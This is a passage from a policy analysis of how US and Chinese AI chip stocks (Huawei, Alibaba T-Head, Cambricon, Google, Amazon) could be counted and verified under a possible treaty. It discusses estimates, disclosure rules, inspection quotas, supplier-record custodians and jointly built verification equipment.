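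Huawei's revenue offers a rough test. Tom's Hardware puts its AI processor revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing by each count gives the average price that Huawei would have received:

$$\frac{\$7.5\text{ billion}}{805{,}000} \approx \$9{,}300 \qquad \frac{\$7.5\text{ billion}}{700{,}000} \approx \$10{,}700 \qquad \frac{\$7.5\text{ billion}}{200{,}000} = \$37{,}500$$

A price of $37,500 would be well above the price of an H100, which is faster than either Ascend. Epoch calculates that Cambricon's main accelerator sold for about $8,500 in the same year. So 200,000 is almost certainly too low as a count of everything Huawei sold. But the test can't distinguish between 700,000 and 805,000, because nobody outside Huawei knows how much of the revenue came from servers and other equipment around the chips.

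### Stockpiled dies and imported memory

A production balance works badly for Huawei because the company built up large stocks of foreign parts before export controls stopped it.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of the controls. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so the 2025 output in their estimate used:

$$152{,}000 + 2 \times 653{,}000 \approx 1.46 \text{ million dies}$$

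The roughly 507,000 chips counted for 2024, most of them 910Bs, used perhaps another 560,000 dies, bringing the total for the two years to about 2 million. In principle, Huawei could have made all these chips from its TSMC stock and had nearly 900,000 dies left, not counting losses in packaging.

SMIC was making Ascend dies at the same time. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which would take about 2.5 million dies. If that forecast was right, Huawei ended the year with at least a million unpackaged dies. An inspector with SMIC's complete wafer records for 2025 would still not know how many Ascends Huawei finished that year, or how many it could finish the next.

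TSMC's records would help only with the total. Huawei has used shell companies to order from TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues, so its name may not appear in the order book. Inspectors would have to identify the dies by their design.

Memory deliveries put a firm but loose upper limit on the number of finished chips. Patel and colleagues count 13 million imported HBM stacks, which they say is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Memory delivered in that month could have gone into an accelerator at any time in the next two years. Other memory came in attached to non-functional chips, so customs officers would not have recorded it as memory.

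Patel and colleagues' forecast from these figures shows how much the stockpiles matter. They expected imported memory to run out by the end of 2025 and China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. They wrote that without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

IDC's count for the first half of 2026 suggests otherwise. According to Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in those six months, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei may have had more imported memory than SemiAnalysis thought, or smugglers may have brought in more. CXMT may also have expanded faster than expected, since Patel and colleagues had warned that their forecast could prove too low, or the new Ascend models may need fewer memory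 stacks. To tell these explanations apart, an inspector would need the opening stock of dies and memory, the entry Huawei could most easily falsify.

### Chips, dies and forecasts in 2026

Full-year figures for 2026 are still plans and forecasts, and they count different things.

- People familiar with Huawei's plans expected about 1.5 million AI chips, twice the 2025 total, including about 750,000 of the new Ascend 950 series, according to UDN.
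- Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives up to 1.6 million dies, a figure that includes dies already in stock.
- DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, forecast that all Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators and that Huawei would supply more than half, which means at least 1.06 million.

The first two figures are similar in size but not directly comparable, because 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 chips if each chip used two. The DIGITIMES forecast is narrower in scope than IDC's count. It represents growth of 136%, so DIGITIMES must have counted about 900,000 Chinese accelerators in 2025, when IDC counted 1.65 million.

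To reach 1.5 million chips, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 in the second half of 2026, about 60% more than IDC counted in the first half. It may not be able to supply that many. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. In a shortage, Huawei has to divide its chips between its customers and its own cloud, and none of these totals shows how many go to each.

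IDC also doesn't say whether its figures include smuggled chips, as Baptista and Pan note. Its report credits Nvidia with 678,000 chips in China in the first half of 2026, although Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive had put the company's share of the market at zero.

### What Alibaba's chip counts cover

T-Head, Alibaba's wholly owned chip subsidiary, is much smaller. It designs the Zhenwu series of accelerators. Press reports in 2025 said that a Chinese foundry had replaced TSMC as its manufacturer. etnet's *【ＡＩ】阿里平頭哥上線自研AI芯片「真武810E」，服務國家電網等超400家客戶* (2026) lists state bodies, including the State Grid and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among more than 400 customers, and reports several clusters of 10,000 chips each in Alibaba's cloud.

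Published counts of T-Head's chips range from over 100,000 to 560,000, largely because they cover different chips and periods.

| Count | Date or period | Who gave it | What it seems to cover |
|---:|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | January 2026 | Press reports | Zhenwu chips on Alibaba's public cloud |
| "Several hundred thousand" | February 2026 | People close to Alibaba | All Zhenwu chips shipped so far |
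| 470,000 | To February 2026 | Alibaba | All T-Head AI chips shipped so far |
| 560,000 | To May 2026 | Alibaba | Probably the same |
| 265,000 | 2025 | IDC | One year's shipments |
| About 140,000 | First half of 2026 | IDC | Half a year's shipments |

The lowest figure, "over 100,000" in CIW's *Alibaba's AI cloud hits US$5B run rate*, refers to chips on the public cloud platform, where customers rent machines by the hour. That would leave out chips that Alibaba reserves for its own work and any that it sells. The larger press figure, in China Daily's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*, covers all chips shipped, so the two reports don't contradict each other.

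Alibaba gave the 470,000 figure on its March 2026 earnings call. In the transcript published by the broker Futu, an executive says T-Head had shipped this many "AI chips" in business deployments through Alibaba Cloud. The wording may include older products, such as the Hanguang 800, a chip for running trained models.

IDC's figures suggest that it does. At IDC's rate for early 2026, T-Head shipped about 47,000 chips in January and February. Subtracting those and the 265,000 for 2025 from Alibaba's February total leaves about 158,000 chips that must either have shipped before 2025 or be missing from IDC's count. Alibaba's later growth is closer to IDC's figures. Its total rose by 90,000 from February to May, or roughly 30,000 a month, compared with IDC's average of 23,000.

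### Does Alibaba sell the chips or rent them out?

On the same call, Alibaba said that more than 60% of T-Head's chips "serve external customers". An AI-generated summary on the page of Caixin Global's *Alibaba Cloud revenue jumps 36% as AI strategy pays off* (2026) rephrases this as chips "used by external clients". It is unclear from either phrase who owns the chips or whose building they are in.

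Whether Alibaba's customers rent or buy chips determines whose account should include 282,000 of them, or 60 percent of the 470,000 total. If customers only rent time on these chips, all 470,000 are at Alibaba's sites, except any it has retired. If customers have bought them and installed them elsewhere, Alibaba should declare about 188,000, and an inspector would have to find the rest in other companies' accounts.

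The executive's statement more naturally refers to renting, because it described deployments through Alibaba Cloud, which says it combines T-Head's chips with its own models and infrastructure to deliver AI services to external customers. By early August 2026, more than 650 customers had used machines built on T-Head's newer M890 chip through Alibaba Cloud, according to UDN's *阿里巴巴正式公告 旗下晶片公司平頭哥擬分拆赴港上市* (2026).

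But Alibaba does supply some hardware to others. In September 2025, Chinese state television showed a chart of a data center in Qinghai province belonging to the state-owned carrier China Unicom. According to UDN's *傳阿里旗下晶片公司「平頭哥」擬獨立上市 效能直追輝達H20*, four Chinese suppliers had contracts there for 22,832 cards, 16,384 of them from T-Head. The T-Head figure is about 6% of the 282,000, and it is an exact count with a known customer and place, which is rare for any in-house chip.

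Alibaba (2026) also reports "compute equipment solutions revenue" separately from recurring cloud revenue in its results for the September quarter, so equipment is a distinct line of business. If the press reports are right that the public cloud held only a little over 100,000 Zhenwu chips, rentals there can't account for all 282,000. The rest could be older chips, private clouds on customers' premises or later additions to the public cloud. The most likely explanation is a mixture, mostly rentals, but Alibaba's statement doesn't establish the proportions.

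Alibaba's accounts don't help much either. Its capital expenditure was 50.48 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the September quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. T-Head's revenue is 10 billion yuan a year, according to Caixin Global's summary. Dividing that by the 265,000 chips that IDC counted in 2025 gives about 38,000 yuan per chip, though T-Head also sells other kinds of chip. At that price, 1% of one quarter's capital expenditure would pay for some 13,000 accelerators. Alibaba's consolidated accounts also cancel out sales between its own companies, so its published revenue doesn't include T-Head's chip sales to Alibaba Cloud.

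### Stock market rules and the T-Head prospectus

T-Head's planned share listing could reveal those internal sales. Alibaba announced on November 10, 2026, that T-Head had filed confidentially in Hong Kong on September 11, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI chip unit T-Head files for Hong Kong IPO*. The Standard's *Alibaba's chip unit T-Head eyes US$3 billion Hong Kong IPO in 2027* (2026) reports that T-Head hopes to raise $2–3 billion in 2027.

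A Hong Kong prospectus normally contains about three years of audited accounts, the share of revenue from the five largest customers, and the terms of the company's dealings with its parent. A T-Head prospectus should therefore show how much revenue came from Alibaba and how much from outsiders. Many manufacturers' prospectuses also give sales volumes and average prices. However, companies often replace customers' and suppliers' names with letters, so the foundry might appear only as "Supplier A".

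T-Head will remain an Alibaba subsidiary after the listing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里巴巴旗下平头哥申请赴港上市 拟分拆晶片业务* (2026). Alibaba's own accounts would therefore still cancel out the internal sales, but T-Head's separate accounts would include them. If the listing goes ahead, the public may learn more about T-Head's sales to Alibaba than about Broadcom's sales of TPUs to Google.

Cambricon, a merchant chip maker listed in Shanghai, already reports how many units it produces and sells, because Chinese rules call for listed companies that mainly sell goods to disclose quantities as well as revenue. None of the large American chip designers publishes equivalent figures. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of the 117,436 units Cambricon sold in 2025 were small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 accelerators.

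This also allows a rare check of IDC's estimates. Khaleej Times reports that IDC counted about 116,000 Cambricon cards in 2025, about 5% more than Epoch's figure for accelerators. A similar error for Huawei would be about 40,000 chips. But the Huawei error could be larger, because IDC could compare its Cambricon estimate with a published total and has no such total for Huawei.

A production target is much weaker evidence than a count of actual units. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 units in 2026. IDC puts Cambricon's share of the 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half at 5%, or about 100,000 units.

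Kunlunxin, the chip unit of the search company Baidu, filed confidentially for its own Hong Kong listing in January 2026. Outsiders can't get a unit count from a confidential filing, so the best figures are again IDC's, which give Kunlunxin about 116,000 cards in 2025 and 4% of the market, or roughly 80,000 cards, in the first half of 2026.

Huawei has none of these obligations to stock market investors. It publishes an annual report with audited accounts voluntarily, and it could stop or leave out whatever it liked. Alibaba has its main listings in both New York and Hong Kong, which exposes it to foreign regulators too. In December 2022, the American audit regulator announced that it had secured complete access to the working papers of audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which Beijing had refused for years. Those inspections check the auditors' work rather than count chips, but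 they show that Beijing has let foreign inspectors examine sensitive company records when Chinese companies stood to lose their American listings.

### Records that Beijing already holds

The Chinese government probably knows far more about both fleets than any outside analyst. Its tax authority collects electronic invoices for most sales between companies, and these list the goods, quantity and price. A sale of Ascend chips from Huawei to Tencent should therefore leave an official record, although a transfer within one legal entity might not.

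Other records would help complete the count. Baptista and Pan report that companies must apply to import the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. Officials can therefore see what each applicant requested. State-owned customers such as China Unicom and the State Grid have their own contracts and asset registers. According to Patel and colleagues, a state investment fund put $2 billion into CXMT. As an investor, the fund could ask about memory production. Large data centers also need official approval for their energy use before construction.

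Some of this information is public, mostly in Chinese. In June 2026, months before Alibaba announced the listing, the company register showed that a T-Head company had raised its capital from 300 million to 1 billion yuan, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Tender notices and local government announcements can reveal where chips went, and the Qinghai figures came from a few seconds of television.

If China signed an agreement, its government could use these files to prepare a declaration quickly. The files would be weaker as proof, because the government making the declaration would also control the evidence for it. Inspectors would need to compare the files with records outside China, such as Samsung's memory deliveries, TSMC's wafer logs and foreign toolmakers' sales to Chinese plants.

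### The four companies compared

The table applies each check to Google, Amazon, Huawei and Alibaba as things stood in late 2026, without a treaty.

| Check | Google | Amazon | Huawei | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Audited public filings with no TPU count; Broadcom's revenue gives a second view | Audited public filings; one voluntary count of Trainium2 | Voluntary annual report; no public Ascend count | Audited public filings; voluntary totals; T-Head prospectus may follow |
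| Production | Private records at Broadcom, TSMC and memory makers, in several countries | Much the same, with Marvell and Alchip as partners | Records at SMIC and perhaps Huawei's own plants; large stocks of foreign dies and memory | Chinese foundry, according to press reports; few public details |
| Inspection | None so far; needs Washington's consent | None so far; needs Washington's consent | None so far; needs Beijing's consent and access to many customers' sites | None so far; needs Beijing's consent; most chips probably at Alibaba's sites |
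| Remote search | Many large sites known from permits and images | Large sites known, but standard buildings are hard to recognize | Horinger well studied; most chips not located | Several clusters reported; one outside site with an exact count |

Company law explains most of the first row, and a company's nationality is a poor guide to what its accounts contain. Huawei reveals little because it is unlisted, while Alibaba has published chip totals twice and Cambricon reports more than any of the American companies.

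Google and Huawei differ in the production row because Google's suppliers are spread over several countries, while Huawei's newer ones are all under one government and some may belong to Huawei itself. American export controls contributed to this by giving Huawei a reason to stockpile parts, hide its orders and move production to China.

State control matters for inspection in both the United States and China, because neither government has agreed to admit the other's inspectors. It matters more for remote search, because American construction permits are public, while the Chinese government can withhold the equivalent documents.

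Some of the remaining gap exists only because most of the analysts cited here write in English and know American suppliers best. Yet outsiders overestimated Amazon's Trainium2 fleet by a factor of about 1.8, while the highest and lowest private estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of less than 1.2. This narrow range doesn't mean the Huawei estimates are more accurate, because Huawei has published no count to test them against.

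## Setting terms when one side is easier to see

An agreement on AI chips between the United States and China would cover two unequal stocks. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that five American companies held about 14 million H100e and that China had perhaps 2 million, including smuggled chips. The American stock is also much better documented.

The same rules would therefore expose different things in each country. If both governments opened their data centers, Beijing would get a closer look at an industry it can already study from public documents, while Washington would see much of China's industry for the first time. Beijing would still worry about a small percentage error in a huge American count, and Washington about undeclared buildings in China.

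### American objections

American officials could object that a chip count would miss much of China's computing power. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute expected nearly a third of China's advanced compute to come from rented data centers abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. An agreement that counted only legally bought chips inside China could therefore miss almost 40% of the total. Declarations by the companies that host the rented chips would cover most of this gap, but only if their governments joined the agreement.

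Verification could also expose chip designs to theft, because independently checking the speed of a TPU requires stripping the chip down and scanning its circuits. Google would probably lose more from a leaked scan than Huawei would, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China is "probably many years behind" in chips. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

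In an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. Good verification would help with that doubt. But some American objections are to the limits themselves. Verification would not persuade Bessent, who argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

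### Chinese objections

China could fear that inspectors would find the weak points in its chip supply, and that the United States would use that information to design export controls. A chip account that lists unfinished stock would make this easy. Huawei's 910C accelerator uses about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei declared 4 million unused stacks and was finishing 100,000 chips a month, anyone with the declaration could calculate that its memory would run out in five months. The United States could time new controls on memory for that month.

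Recent events make this fear reasonable. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白* reports that on December 1 the commerce ministry described the American restrictions on chips and overseas computing power as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI.

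China could also object that the United States can privately check China's figures. Many of the foreign companies that have supplied Chinese chipmakers are American or based in countries with close ties to the United States. Analysts at SemiAnalysis have already estimated how many processor dies Huawei obtained from TSMC and how many memory stacks it imported, and the American government can probably learn more. China has no comparable way to track Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google.

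Washington could reply that anyone in Beijing can read Alphabet's annual report and the permits for its data centers. That is a fair answer about finding sites, but China can't use those documents to verify a count to within several hundred thousand chips, so its objection is stronger on chip counts.

The American advantage will shrink as Huawei moves to Chinese foundries and memory makers. This gives the United States a reason to settle terms soon and China a reason to wait. China may also see some value in being hard to measure, since a rival that can't tell how much compute China has may overestimate the amount.

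### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

These objections are mostly about what a check reveals besides the number of chips. The War on the Rocks essay draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. States need access to judge whether a rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses they could exploit in a later war.

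The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are easy to see and hard to mistake for anything else, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The essay places AI clusters between the two. They are large industrial sites with a visible power supply, but one cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

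Other researchers have discussed parts of this problem separately. For example, *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological agreements about balancing power between nations, adapting to new technology, and trading off transparency against security. The War on the Rocks essay argues that in AI these problems make each other worse.

Suppose a laboratory's monitors send a treaty body one short message a day, confirming that no training run has exceeded the limit. A rival could combine months of these messages with power readings, satellite images and job advertisements to work out when the laboratory starts new models. The laboratory would then want to report less, which would make the other side less sure of compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement on that side could then demand still more access. Better AI would speed up this cycle by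 helping analysts find both violations and secrets in the same data.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a working system. Its strength should also depend on how often monitors report and in how much detail. A quarterly chip count gives four numbers a year for each site, which reveal little about a laboratory's experiments, while constant monitoring of chip use could reveal much more. This is a good reason to agree on chip counts before checks of use, although the counts would still reveal supply weaknesses.

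The essay also considers a weaker bargain than a limit on AI development, in which each side would declare its largest training runs in advance but would not have to stop them. This could suit two rivals who both want to avoid surprises. But a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival, so even this bargain depends on what each side believes about the race.

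### Equal rules or equal doubt

Equal rules are the easiest terms for either government to defend at home. Bessent has called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and the Chinese commerce ministry uses similar language. Under equal rules, both countries would file the same forms, accept the same inspections and meet the same accuracy standard.

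However, an accuracy standard written as a percentage allows a much larger gap in the larger stock. The table assumes stocks of 14 million and 2 million H100e and applies the earlier formula, in which the smallest gap inspectors can reliably detect is 3.29 times the standard error.

| Rule | US standard error | Chinese standard error | Smallest US gap detected | Smallest Chinese gap detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
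| Same percentage error | 1.5% | 1.5% | 690,000 H100e | 99,000 H100e |
| Same detectable gap | 0.2% | 1.5% | 100,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |

The same percentage error in counting chips would let the United States hide seven times as much compute as China could. To give both sides the same assurance about declared stock, inspectors would have to count American chips about seven times as precisely as Chinese ones.

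The imbalance is reversed for undeclared sites, because they are harder to find in China than in the United States. A search that found nothing would therefore leave more doubt about China. China would have to let searchers see much more to reduce that doubt to the level remaining about the United States.

Leaving each country with the same amount of doubt about the other is therefore a better goal than applying the same procedures to both, because each would provide the evidence that the other lacks. The United States would accept stricter counting, and China would accept more searching. This goal would also reward openness, since a country that published permits and production figures would need fewer visits.

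But any figure for the chance that a country has a hidden site would be a guess, and a treaty body that used different guesses for the two countries would in effect publish how much it distrusted each. A sensible compromise would be to write equal duties into the treaty, set one goal quantity in H100e for both countries, and let the technical staff decide where extra checks were needed.

### Inspection quotas

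A quota limits the number of visits, so each government knows in advance how much access it is accepting. It also stops inspectors from using constant visits to harass a company or collect its secrets.

Equal inspection quotas would cover a larger share of sites in the country that has fewer of them. If the United States had 200 large data centers and China had 40, then 20 visits a year to each country would reach a tenth of the American sites and half of the Chinese ones. Dividing visits by declared capacity would instead send most of them to the United States. Of 40 visits, 35 would go there and only five to China, where Washington has more doubts about hidden sites.

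A fixed quota of inspections can also be too small to settle a suspicion. If intelligence agencies suspected 20 buildings and one held a hidden cluster, three randomly chosen visits would have a 15% chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 35% chance. In 1963, Moscow proposed three inspections a year and Washington proposed seven.

The agreement should set separate quotas for routine and challenge inspections. The number of routine inspections could scale with declared capacity, and each side could have an equal number of challenge inspections to use wherever it had the greatest doubt. Unused challenge inspections could carry over to the next year, so that neither side felt it had to use them before they expired.

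### Opening up in stages

The two governments could also begin with checks that expose little and add others later. Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by how much cooperation they need, and an agreement could introduce them in that order, starting with those that need the least. Satellites and other national technical means need little or none, inspections need the host's consent, and some methods need rules about the hardware.

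This would limit what either side lost if the agreement failed early. Baker recommends first building an incomplete verification system, along with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to. Inspectors could practice on a few sites, and companies could find out which procedures revealed too much before every data center had to follow them.

However, the early stages would leave the greatest doubts, and either government could take the benefits of the first stage and then delay the next. Delay does more harm when the stock of chips is growing quickly. If the stock kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, it would be nine times as large after the two-year introduction, and about 89% of the computing power would have arrived during that period. Counts at packaging plants should therefore start in the first stage, even if full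 access to data centers comes later. Each later stage should also have a date, and either side should be able to suspend its obligations if the other misses it.

### Giving supplier records to a third party

Foundries, memory makers, packaging plants and design partners could file their shipment records with a neutral custodian, perhaps the treaty's technical secretariat or an accounting firm that both governments accepted. The custodian would compare these records with the owners' chip accounts and tell both governments whether the figures matched. It would give the secretariat more detail only when they didn't.

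China would benefit mainly from being able to check on Google and Amazon, which it can't do today. Huawei could also declare its memory stock without showing Washington when it would run out. American companies would be protected too, because Beijing would learn that Broadcom's records matched Google's declaration without seeing TPU prices or production plans.

The custodian couldn't remove Washington's private check, because suppliers would keep their original records and the American government could still ask for them. The custodian would also create a single archive covering most of the world's AI chip production, which intelligence agencies would work hard to copy. The parties could reduce the damage from a theft by splitting each record between two custodians, so that neither half was readable alone. They could also forbid the use of treaty data to design export controls, although China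 would find it hard to prove that Washington had broken that rule.

### Equipment that both sides build

If neither side trusts the other's instruments, the two sides could design and build instruments together. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data center with a data center that both sides have checked and that can analyze sensitive information without revealing it. Joint equipment would be especially useful for in-house chips because the owner otherwise controls the chip, its firmware and its diagnostic software.

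Both sides could test a batch of devices by taking apart a random sample. If someone had altered 5% of a large batch, each side would need to dismantle 59 devices to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one, provided its engineers could recognize the alteration. The two governments could then install the rest in both countries under the same rules.

Joint work would take time and might reveal how each country protects its own hardware. It would also be politically difficult in Washington. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China. Simple instruments made with older manufacturing processes would be easier to share than advanced processors, so a power meter or camera seal would be a better first project than a new security chip.

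Researchers from both countries have started to discuss such work. On November 24, 2026, the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve authors, including Chinese and Western scholars. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could help the two countries cooperate on risks that cross borders. They look at how to turn broad AI governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

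For chips, oversight could mean inspecting sites and company records. Proof could mean using cryptography or recomputation to show that a developer ran the job it declared. Infrastructure could mean relying on meters, network taps or the hardware itself. These approaches would address different objections. More oversight would help Washington look for undeclared sites, proofs could protect model secrets, and jointly tested infrastructure would make each side less dependent on the other's equipment.

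Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing, and work with governments and companies. The paper suggests that Chinese and Western researchers can describe the problem in the same terms, but it is not a proposal from either government. It covers shared safety commitments in general, and a chip count would be only one possible part of them.

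### What the governments have discussed

The official talks are about risks and incidents. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere.

The talks in September followed that approach. On September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). They held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

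After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not even use the same name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government on an "AI Dialogue".

An incident channel needs far less trust than a chip count, because a government sends an alert after something has gone wrong and decides what to include. A chip count requires both governments to give numbers in advance and let someone check them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel, both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for telling each other. A chip registry would also need domestic reporting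 rules and an agreed threshold.

In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's published account mentioned human control of AI but no specific military limits. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

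UDN reported that the United States and China had confirmed November 27 for their next AI dialogue, but no account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, similarly suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, though neither topic involves counting chips.

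VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. Relations have since been calm in some areas and tense in others. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports growing contact between the two militaries but slow progress on an agreement to prevent accidents. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the December G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027.

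Export controls would be hard to keep out of talks on counting chips, because the same supplier records could serve both purposes. In their existing dialogue, the two governments could still take a small step by agreeing on how to convert different chips into H100e and which number format to use. Neither would have to reveal how many chips it has.
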